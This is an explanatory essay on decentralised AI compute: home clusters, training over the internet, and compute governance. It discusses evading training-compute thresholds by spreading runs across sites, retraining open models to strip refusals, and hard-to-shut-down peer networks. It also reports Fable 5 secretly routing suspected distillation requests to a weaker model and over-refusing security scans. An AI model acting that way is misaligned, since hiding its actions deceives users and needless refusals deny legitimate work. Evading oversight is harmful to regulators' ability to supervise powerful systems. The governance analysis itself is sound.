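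The five companies rent out much of the compute they own, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates that OpenAI has access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a ninth of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in December 2025.

The five also do not act as one owner. If they held equal shares, each would have about 14 per cent. The rest belongs to a mixed group that includes dozens of smaller cloud companies. The largest of these, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centres. The group also includes "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for investments that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but according to Epoch AI, companies seem to own most of them. Someone who loses access to one cloud therefore has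 other places to go, though nearly all of them are companies rather than communities or individuals.

### What a home cluster needs

As a remedy, Foresight proposes a cluster that an average person could set up at home, and has called for prototypes, simple software and a business plan for selling the clusters. Whether this is realistic depends mostly on memory, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the processor has to read the weights needed for each token from memory.

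The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits reduces this to 500 GB, with some loss of accuracy. Gaming graphics cards typically hold up to 32 GB, so storing the rounded weights would take at least sixteen of them. The cards also need memory to keep track of each conversation, so the total would be more than 500 GB.

How fast the computer reads its memory then limits how fast it can generate tokens. If it reads 819 GB a second and the model uses every weight for every token, it can generate at most 1.6 tokens a second. But many very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes one that will use 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model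 uses 40 billion, the computer reads 20 GB per token and the limit rises to 41 tokens a second. All 500 GB must still be in memory, because the next token may need different weights.

The table applies this sum to three real machines, using the manufacturers' specifications. The prices for the two home set-ups are US launch prices from 2025. Memory chips have become much more expensive since then, so a buyer today will probably pay more.

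| Set-up | Total memory | Price | Upper limit for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Apple Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips | 1,024 GB | $19,000 | 41 tokens a second |
| Five Nvidia DGX Sparks | 640 GB | $20,000 | 14 tokens a second |
| One server with eight Nvidia H200 processors | 1,128 GB | Several hundred thousand dollars | 1,920 tokens a second |

The two home clusters cost about the same, but the Macs read their memory three times as fast. Adding more machines of the same kind makes room for a larger model but doesn't necessarily make it faster, because in the simplest arrangement each machine holds some of the model's layers and the machines run one after another. Real speeds are well below these limits, especially for the server, whose processors have to keep exchanging results. Even so, half the Macs' limit would be 20 tokens, or about 15 words, a second, which is faster than people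 read. Home machines are much less suited to agents that have to work through long documents, because taking in text depends more on raw processing power, and they have far less of it.

A person can therefore run a trillion-parameter model at home for about the price of a car. A grant at the top of Foresight's typical range would have bought five such pairs of Macs at the 2025 price. Home clusters can't easily match a data centre's cost per token, because a data centre serves many people at once. When fifty users are waiting for their next token, a server can read a weight once and apply it for everyone who needs it, while a home computer reads the same weight for one person.

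If the Macs last four years, they cost $13 a day. An owner who uses them for two hours a day at 20 tokens a second gets 144,000 tokens, at about $90 per million before electricity. Running them day and night would lower that to $7.50 per million. Foresight suggests selling the idle hours through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. This could help, but buyers would compare the owner's price with those of data centres that share every read among dozens of customers. Most owners would probably have to value privacy or independence enough to pay extra for it.

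### How far open models trail

A home cluster's capabilities are limited by the models its owner can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap may be smaller now if Kimi K3 performs at the frontier, as Axios reported, but that judgement is less precise than Epoch AI's estimate.

A four-month lag is very short, but it applies to the best open models, which can be far too big for an ordinary computer. Someone with one gaming graphics card has to run a much smaller model and will be further behind. A comparison of published models also leaves out models that the laboratories have not released, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

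Owners of home clusters still depend on whoever trains the models to release the weights. People who don't want to depend on that decision have to train models too, and since none of them has enough hardware alone, they would have to do it together.

### Training over ordinary internet links

In the usual method of training on many processors, each group of processors has a full copy of the model and works on different text. At every step, each group calculates a small change to every weight, and all the groups average their changes before the next step. Inside a data centre, the averaging takes a fraction of a second.

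Exchanging changes takes far longer over the internet. For a model with ten billion parameters at 16 bits each, one set of changes is 20 GB, which takes 160 seconds to send at 1 gigabit a second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, needed about 23 seconds of computing per step. If its machines had exchanged full changes after every step at that speed, they would have spent seven-eighths of their time waiting. Exchanging changes only once every 500 steps reduces the average delay to a negligible 0.32 seconds a step.

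Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that a model can still learn well with so little contact. Their procedure, developed at Google DeepMind, has an inner loop of local training and an outer update that brings the sites back together:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for 500 steps without contacting the others.
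3. Each site works out how far every weight has moved since the start of the round, and sends these differences.
4. The system averages the differences from all the sites.
5. An outer update moves the shared model in the direction of the average. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts the next round.

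This is a variant of federated learning that combines long rounds of local training with momentum in the outer update.

The researchers tested DiLoCo with eight sites on a model of 150 million parameters. They scored it by perplexity, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single site that made eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When DiLoCo's sites communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent.

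These models were tiny, however, with at most 400 million parameters, and most of the tests started from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of normal training. Training also becomes less efficient as sites are added. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight has the same effect as a 1.5-fold cut in computing power. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the computing of a single data centre to produce an equally good model. That is a serious handicap, but a network with enough spare hardware could make up for it.

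DiLoCo also requires every site to have room for the whole model and the extra data used in training, so most home computers can't use it to train large models. The alternative is to split the model into stages and put each on a different machine, but the machines then have to send each other intermediate results constantly. In one recent model with 8.6 billion parameters, a single batch of these results would have come to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. The developers designed the model so that each stage sends only a hundredth as much, which cut the time to about 0.03 seconds.

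Large companies may benefit as much from this research as volunteers do. Google staff have continued the work, for example in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the methods can also help companies reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

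### The largest runs so far

The last column of the table compares each run's training operations with Grok 4's, which at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> is the largest total Epoch AI knows of. The figures for the runs use a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters in use. The exception is Pluralis-8B, whose developers measured the total.

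| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who took part | Computing compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 1/8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, open to anyone with the hardware | 1/1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors' machines, plus the organisers' own | 1/16,000 |

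Covenant-72B, the largest of these, is also the most impressive. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text and released in 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent and Llama 2 scored 65.6. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, including one on completing everyday descriptions, where it scored 84.3 per cent and Covenant-72B scored 80.6. Clark (2026) judged in his newsletter (*ImportAI 449*) that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in centralised training, but the test scores support his judgement.

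The earlier runs did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU and Consilience scored 24.2 per cent, while guessing among the four answers would give 25 per cent. Consilience had four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and more training text, so size is not a reliable way to judge such projects. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the Consilience run as a demonstration that training at this scale over the internet was possible, and announces a shift "from provability to performance".

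The phrase "open to anyone" also needs qualifying, because each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which together cost about as much as a house. On average, the model used contributions from 16.9 participants at a time. Participation was lower than planned, so the organisers had to extend the training schedule to reach their target.

The participants reduced communication by training for 30 steps at a time and then sending only the largest changes. In most parts of the model, they divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest changes in each, using 2 bits for each change and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits per block, whereas sending every change at 32 bits would have taken 146 times as many. Each participant saved the changes it had not sent and added most of their value to the next round.

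Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures seem inconsistent, because one participant's compressed changes for the whole model come to about 2 GB, and downloading nineteen such files at that speed would take ten minutes. It would take about 75 seconds at 500 mega*bytes* a second, so the paper may give the wrong unit. If so, the run needed connections that are common in data centres but rare in homes.

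Pluralis-8B came closer to training on people's own computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) divided the model into seven stages and trained it for 40 days from 14 May 2026. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The run processed 63 per cent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised run would have, and the model learned nearly as well as one trained centrally for comparison.

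More than half of the contributors' machines had gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer needs, and 22 per cent had a type of card made for data centres. This suggests that many contributors had rented servers. If so, ownership was less dispersed than the list of 330 machines suggests. Pluralis, the company behind the project, also ran about 44 machines itself, while only around 60 outside machines could take part at a time. No contributor ever had the full weights. But Pluralis ran machines at every stage and stored copies of the model as it trained, so it could presumably have assembled them, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has them.

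Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across a network. In this later part of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, and the machines making them don't need to send each other changes to the model's weights. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect later did a larger reinforcement learning run, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

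### Catching up with the frontier

Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about a thousand times as much compute as the largest training run over the internet. Newer models have probably used even more, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. The largest internet runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up with the frontier in roughly five and a half years.

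Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because the organisers would struggle to find enough machines. It thinks existing techniques could probably be combined to train a frontier-sized model over the internet. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, simulates proteins for medical research. If it had run at its peak for 100 days, it could have done about 4 per cent of the computing used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network is a more hopeful precedent, with equipment worth around $30 billion. AI chips worth that much could train a model with about six times as much computing as Grok 4. But Bitcoin's contributors receive coins they can sell at once, whereas a model earns nothing while it is still being trained.

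BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the blockchain network behind Covenant-72B was aiming for a trillion-parameter model, almost fourteen times as large. The report describes only a target, and it comes from a company that sells blockchain services.

A donation is supporting a larger training run than any volunteer network has managed. The foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori gave Open Athena the use of enough processors to start training the Marin model in September 2026. The model will learn from 18 trillion tokens, which takes about five times the computing of Covenant-72B, and the developers expect to finish the main stage on 1 December. They publish their code, experiments and training logs as they go. This makes Marin unusually open, but its hardware is not dispersed and it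 depends on one donor.

### Faulty and dishonest contributors

When a network accepts work from strangers, some of it is likely to be bad. A graphics card may make errors, a contributor may copy someone else's results to collect a reward, and an attacker may try to ruin the model. Early projects mostly avoided this problem. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run whose organisers admitted only machines on an approved list and assumed that all their calculations were correct. The run took 22 days on consumer hardware, while a standard eight-processor server would have taken more than three months.

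Covenant-72B accepted contributions from strangers and tested them with a system called Gauntlet. A program called a validator measures how well the model predicts a few passages of text with and without a participant's changes. If the changes improve the predictions, the participant's score goes up. Testing everyone every round would be slow, so the validator tests a few participants per round and keeps a running ranking. It also runs quick checks on all of them, such as whether they are training the current version of the model.

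Participants are told to train on different text, which helps the validator catch copying. An honest participant's changes should help most with its assigned text. If they help more with other text, the participant probably copied them or trained on something else, and it gets a negative score. Gauntlet also scales everyone's changes to a similar overall size so that one participant can't swamp the others. Without this scaling, if nineteen participants proposed changing a weight by 0.01 and an attacker proposed −10, a plain average would move the weight by about −0.49.

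These tests are good at catching laziness and crude sabotage. They are much weaker against a patient attacker, who could do honest work and add a hidden back door. The validator would see better predictions and give the attacker a high score. One person who secretly controlled several participants could also get around the limit on size, since each contribution would look normal.

Pluralis relied more on controlling which machines could join. A central service, the Authorizer, checked that each machine was fast enough, had a known identity and ran unmodified software. It then issued a signed pass that the other machines could verify for themselves. The passes soon expired, so Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing its pass. A separate monitor checked that machines were doing their assigned jobs, and the system was set to remove any machine that failed two exchanges within three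 rounds. The owner of a machine may be able to fake the result of the software check unless the machine has trusted hardware.

The Authorizer was also the only part of the system with no substitute. Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless", but 404 of the 612 clients that asked to join never got in, mostly because the run was full. Pluralis could also change the entry requirements at any time. Covenant-72B has a similar weak point, because whoever runs the validator decides whose work counts.

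Singh and colleagues want contributors to prove their work without revealing private data, and suggest cryptographic proofs and reputation scores as possible methods. But anonymity makes cheating harder to punish, since someone with a bad reputation can return under a new name. They therefore propose that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules. This would be better than a single gatekeeper if the super-nodes had different owners, but people who could afford only a home cluster would still be following rules that others enforced.

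## Arguments for and against spreading computing power

Some people see training models over the internet as progress, while others see it as a loophole. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a way to train models on consumer hardware and presents such training as a direct way to tackle the bottleneck of concentrated compute. Many governments hope to use that bottleneck to supervise AI. But the two sides are often talking about different activities, because most of the arguments apply only to running models or only to training them.

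### What an owner can refuse

The Foresight Institute's call for local-compute projects starts its case with running models. The Institute argues that people will soon need AI in order to think, work and pursue their goals, so "access to compute means access to agency in the world".

A tenants' association might use AI to check leases and draft complaints. If the model runs on the association's own computer, no company can read its questions, raise the price or withdraw the model halfway through a dispute. The model also stays the same until the association replaces it. Siegel (2026) points out in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* that someone who asks a closed model the same question a year later may get a different answer and cannot tell whether the world or the model has changed.

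However, the landlord can rent a better model and run a thousand copies of it. In a dispute, the gap between the two sides' computing power matters more than how much either side has, and a computer in the association's office does little to narrow it. Owning a computer gives people a minimum of computing power that nobody can easily take away, but it doesn't make them equal. That minimum is very useful to someone who wants to learn a language or understand a diagnosis, and less useful to someone in a lawsuit.

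Renting a machine to run an open-weight model offers most of the benefits of owning one, as long as several companies compete to rent them out. Ownership matters most to people with reason to fear that every provider will refuse them, such as dissidents or citizens of sanctioned countries.

### Research outside the laboratories

Konwinski argues that if AI could endanger humanity, more researchers should be working to understand it. Konwinski says medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. Researchers need a model's weights and a machine to run them on to study what happens inside it, and ordinary online services provide neither.

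Open models are also easier to use for security work because their owners can retrain them if they refuse a request. In the newsletter issue *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng reports hearing from security officers who are frustrated that the leading closed models refuse to help them. He cites Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards flagged a request to scan a program for security flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find these safeguards too broad.

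The main objection to spreading computing power is that the models most in need of outside evaluation are closed. Researchers can't run these models themselves, however many computers they own, without the developer's permission or a law that gives them access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned what they did because OpenAI let them into its offices. Open models are decent substitutes for many purposes, but not for studying an ability that has so far appeared only in closed models.

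Siegel, who founded Open Athena and so has a stake in the matter, calls open weights "magic numbers" that people can run but not explain. He cares more about seeing the code and data that produced a model. Most developers of open-weight models don't release these, and more hardware won't change that. The research argument therefore supports openness more strongly than it supports private ownership of hardware. For many researchers, a university's shared cluster would work as well as owning machines.

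### How customers lost Mythos

Foresight's complaint about researchers losing access to models overnight accurately describes what happened in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

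The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the only weaknesses found this way were minor and already known. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it wanted its product back. By late June the government had cleared Mythos for about a hundred American companies.

Access had been precarious before then. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a newspaper report that the White House had asked Anthropic not to offer Mythos to more customers, partly because Mythos was good at hacking and partly because Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. Foresight warns of this risk, that a cloud company or a government might decide that somebody else could make better use of the compute.

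But customers who lost access to Mythos would have lost it even if they had owned their own computers, because Anthropic has never released the weights. Anyone using an open-weight model on 12 June could carry on as before, whether they rented or owned the machine. The episode is therefore a strong argument for having an open model to fall back on, but a weaker one for owning hardware, which mainly protects against cloud companies turning customers away.

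Ownership also protects people from rising rents, but it may be expensive. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate that the number of operations AI chips provide per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 each year. At that rate, a buyer who waits four years gets the same processing for 28 per cent of today's price. Foresight expects prices to be higher next year, which is plausible while memory chips are scarce. But anyone who buys a machine to last four years risks overpaying if the long-term fall in prices continues.

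### A hundred thousand home clusters

The most ambitious argument for spreading compute is that whoever controls it can control what everyone else does with AI. The Institute for Decentralized AI concedes that concentrating AI in a few companies should, in theory, make malicious uses less likely, but it says that in practice most of the big companies have accepted military work. They also have no obligation to keep offering their best models to the public, and may stop once the models become valuable enough in war or finance.

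A smaller incident shows how such control can work. Distillation is training one model on the answers of a more capable one. According to the think tank Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Fable 5 originally passed requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers were dismayed, and Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy. Konwinski objects that the company assumed it was entitled to make the decision, regardless of whether the decision was a bad one.

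Home clusters would do very little to reduce this kind of power. If 100,000 households each bought a $20,000 cluster, they would spend $2 billion in total. On the generous assumption that each cluster equals one H100 processor, they would add 100,000 to the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated worldwide. The share held by the five largest owners would fall from 71 per cent to about 70.5 per cent.

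The contrast is even greater for training. If one home cluster could sustain 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, it would take about 158,000 years to match the training of Grok 4. All 100,000 clusters working together would take 19 months, even if they lost no time to communication, and the resulting model would by then be well behind the frontier. *All Watched Over* makes a similar comparison with the 1970s, when computers became small enough to have at home. AI systems are instead moving into ever larger data centres, because adding compute, data and power has been the way to make them more capable.

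The same 100,000 clusters would let each owner run a very large open model in private. They would also give the public an alternative if access to closed models got worse. But they wouldn't give anyone a say in how the next frontier model is made.

### Why regulators count processors

The main case against spreading compute comes from compute governance, which means overseeing AI development by tracking, limiting or verifying the use of large amounts of compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the standard explanation of why it could work. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, which makes them hard to control. Processors are physical objects, and large collections of them have three useful properties:

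- They are detectable, because thousands of specialised chips in one data centre consume a great deal of electricity.
- They are excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip or a cloud company can refuse to rent one out.
- They are quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure how much computing they do.

Computing power is easier to govern partly because only a few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use this to see who is developing powerful AI, steer compute towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules.

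The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can depend on counting. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the text, which presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 processors that each sustain 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second:

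- Together they perform 10,000 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second.
- They need 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 10<sup>18</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds to reach the threshold.
- A day has 86,400 seconds, so this takes about 116 days.

A single processor would need about 3,200 years to reach the computing threshold, so an inspector who knows where the large clusters are knows roughly who could cross it this year. Developers may cross the threshold but must then evaluate the model for serious risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

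Wide distribution weakens all three properties. If the 10,000 processors belong to a thousand owners, there is no single building to notice, no short list of customers to refuse, and no easy way to add up what the owners do together. This matters only if the owners combine their machines to train a model, not if each owner just runs one.

Counting operations has its own problems, even when all the processors are in one place. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dates from 2023 and that dozens of models would soon exceed it. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Rahman uses an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two and a half years a developer could build an equally capable model with a sixteenth of the operations. A fixed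 threshold would then miss that model while covering many bigger ones that were no longer remarkable. Under Article 51, the Commission must update the figure when necessary, but in April it had not committed to doing so.

### Training that nobody reports

Researchers disagree about how much low-communication training threatens these rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warned in 2025 that a developer might divide a large run into parts that each look too small to report. But the paper also says that such methods spread out the computing without reducing how much a model needs. It therefore predicts that the biggest companies, which can use the same methods on far more processors, will stay ahead and that export controls on chips will remain useful.

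Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more worried. He concludes from a simulation that a determined and well-funded developer could spread out a training run to escape the existing and proposed thresholds. The simulation matched the results of Covenant-72B fairly well. But its formulas come mostly from experiments on much smaller models, with no more than sixteen groups of machines, and he extends them far beyond anything tested. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption.

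He also thinks regulators can close most of the gap. A spread-out run is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and these would be hard to hide if a register covered most of the world's chips. He would combine such registers with whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. These measures have a good chance of working because a big secret project needs many people and a lot of money, wherever its hardware is.

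*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a more fundamental doubt, raised by the scholar Mueller. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. The review calls this the strongest sceptical position, and accepts that regulators could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. But Mueller's conclusion seems too strong, because a rule about the largest training runs can be worth having if it catches most of them, unless a single exception would be catastrophic. Similarly, tax officials miss many cash payments but still collect a great deal from large companies.

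Shutting a system down could become harder too. Even with open weights, running a model for millions of users still takes large clusters that a government can find. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out that a network of equals with no central server would have no such place to intervene. In 2025 no training network had reached that stage, and the one that produced Pluralis-8B in 2026 still relied on a central gatekeeper. Supporters of decentralisation usually describe gatekeepers as something to eliminate, but anyone who needs to stop a dangerous model can use them to shut it down.

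### Open weights without safeguards

Preventing misuse depends as much on how models are run as on how they are trained. A company that offers a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, block suspicious ones and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Anthropic says it aimed to make any way around Fable 5's safeguards either narrow or very expensive to find, and kept customers' data for thirty days so that it could investigate attacks. These defences depend on the model staying on the company's machines. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it until it no longer refuses, and nobody monitors what they ask it.

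Running a modified model on a privately owned computer removes one more check, because a cloud company might notice what a customer is doing or respond to a police request. Foresight Institute acknowledges that open source and open compute "can be dangerous in some ways", and replies that centralisation has risks too. That's true, but it doesn't help anyone decide which models are safe to release.

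Siegel takes the objection more seriously than most advocates of open models, accepting that publishing a model differs from publishing a scientific paper because the model has the ability that a paper only describes. But closed models also leak, and users get past their safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent this completely. Siegel therefore asks whether an open model adds much to the risk from what is already available.

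This is the right test, but the answer depends on the task and can change quickly. An open model that explains well-known chemistry adds very little. The first open model able to plan an attack that previously only closed models could plan would add a lot, even if a few people had already tricked a closed model into helping. Artzi compares the open model to a pistol left on the table and the closed one to a pistol in a locked cabinet, where the lock is imperfect but still makes a difference.

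Open-weight models have recently been about four months behind closed ones, so keeping the frontier closed mostly delays misuse. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it. Four months may be enough to repair actively maintained software, but it is far too short to install air filters in every school. Defenders need capable models during that time, so a model that refuses to look for security flaws can do harm as well as good.

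*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that no common standard determines when to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers that let a developer open a model further as tests show it is safe to do so. This would be better than a general rule for or against openness, but it works only if somebody tests the model after trying to remove its safeguards, since other people will remove them within days of release.

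### Slowing down together

Calls to slow AI development have made the number of developers more important. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators to examine AI laboratories. He also wants an exemption from competition law so that the laboratories can coordinate on safety. They may need one because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product usually looks like a cartel.

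Small groups find such agreements easier to make and keep. If each developer has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 77 per cent for five developers and 8 per cent for fifty. Artzi adds that a stable group of large companies is easier to regulate, and that a victim of hacking needs someone to hold liable. If hundreds of groups could train frontier models, a voluntary slowdown would be nearly impossible.

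Foresight's home clusters would let more people run AI models, but a slowdown only has to include those who can train frontier models. That group is small, even counting the several developers of open-weight models who would have to join. Volunteers who train models over the internet are far behind. If the frontier stood still while the largest internet training runs kept growing twentyfold a year, volunteers would still need about 2.3 years to catch up. A six-month pause could therefore leave them out, but a five-year pause would have to include them and would need the registers and inspections that Rahman recommends.

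Supporters of spreading computing power reply that an agreement among a few companies also concentrates power. If five laboratories jointly decide how fast to develop AI, they also decide when everyone else gets better medicine or software. They could adopt safety requirements that only they can afford. Because they would all hold back together, none would lose its lead, and they might find reasons to keep holding back after the danger had passed. Konwinski thinks the instinct to centralise AI for safety has become one of the least examined assumptions in the debate.

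A law has some advantages over a private agreement, since it binds companies that would rather not join and voters can replace the people who wrote it. Constantin notes that much of what Amodei asks for has been law in Europe since August 2025. But the directive of June 2026 is a warning about how governments may use such power. Officials could act within hours because only one company had the models, and they didn't have to explain themselves. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would limit the abuse of central power while keeping the ability to slow down.

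### Chips that prove how they are used

Hardware might reassure regulators without giving them control of every computer. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, describes several ways a chip might prove something about itself.

The simplest check is on a chip's location. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the message and reply have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the computer. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Replies to computers in several places can show which country the chip is in without revealing its exact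 address.

A chip could also sign a record of how much computing it has done for a training run, or show how many other chips it is connected to, while keeping the data and the model secret. An owner who only runs models could then prove, without revealing anything else, that she isn't taking part in a large training run.

Longview considers such devices most useful against those who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, because seals, sensors and occasional inspections can make detection likely. In its view, most companies don't look for ways to break rules, so regulators can check on them by simpler means, while a hostile state that doesn't mind being caught can probably tamper successfully with any chip it holds. The attack on trusted hardware that cost less than $1,000 shows that a chip's secret key may not stay secret from the person who has the chip.

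Some of these mechanisms are much harder to reconcile with local compute than others. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence. Whoever issues the licences can slow down every such chip in the world, including those in people's homes, and local compute is supposed to prevent anyone from having that power. A chip that only reports its location or workload when queried leaves its owner in control.

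Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power. This would suit people who run clusters at home. But a developer could combine many exempt machines if the exemption is generous, and regulators will have to license hobbyists if it is narrow. Limiting the controls to data-centre chips would probably be a workable compromise for now, since people can run large models on other hardware but few would choose to train a frontier model on it.

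### Public compute

Public compute is hardware that governments or charities pay for and researchers share. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit laboratory, announced in May that it had begun using a system for which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia had awarded $152 million. A cloud company manages the machines. GeekWire reports that Ai2 publishes the code, data and training methods behind its models, which is the kind of openness that Siegel considers most important. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* gives a European example, Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre.

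These projects are small by commercial standards. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, estimates that leading in open models takes several clusters of at least 10,000 H100-class processors each. At the prices in Rahman's paper, one such cluster would cost about $500 million, including servers and networking. That is more than three times the Ai2 award and about 5,000 times the top of Foresight's typical grant range. The campaign argues that splitting the money among many small projects would not produce a leading model.

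To spread the ability to train frontier models beyond a few companies, the public would have to concentrate a great deal of hardware in a few places. This argument directly challenges decentralisation, but the people making it share many of decentralisation's aims. Stanford HAI, a university institute, favours partnerships that share compute across borders, which would at least divide control of the clusters. Konwinski wants a well-funded research commons but admits that its budget still wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas that the laboratories overlook.

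A government that pays for a public computing cluster can end the funding or reserve the machines for defence, so the cluster doesn't protect anyone against the government. Private ownership offers better protection, but public clusters are better at giving researchers enough processors to train models too large for any household to handle and study their inner workings.

### Free to run, supervised to train

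A compromise that combines several of these ideas would let people run most models on their own machines and reserve oversight for the largest training runs. It is attractive because the arguments for and against spreading compute mostly concern different activities:

| Argument | Activity | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| People need AI that nobody can withdraw | Running | Open models and a choice of places to run them |
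| Outsiders should be able to study AI | Mostly running | Open models, published training data and a right to test closed models |
| A few companies shape the most capable models | Training | Public clusters and competition law |
| Criminals can remove safeguards | Mostly running | Tests before a developer releases the weights |
| Regulators may lose sight of large runs | Training | Chip registers, inspections and whistleblowers |
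| Too many developers could not agree to slow down | Training | Rules for everyone above a threshold |

A home cluster is relevant to the first two arguments, and it makes the fourth somewhat worse. It has almost no effect on the other three, so regulators who worry about training have little reason to oppose it.

The distinction between running and training AI models is becoming less clear, because in reinforcement learning a model runs to attempt problems and is then trained on the results. Thousands of home clusters could therefore contribute to a large training project by running these attempts. Oversight would have to focus on the project that collects the results, because inspecting any one machine would reveal little.

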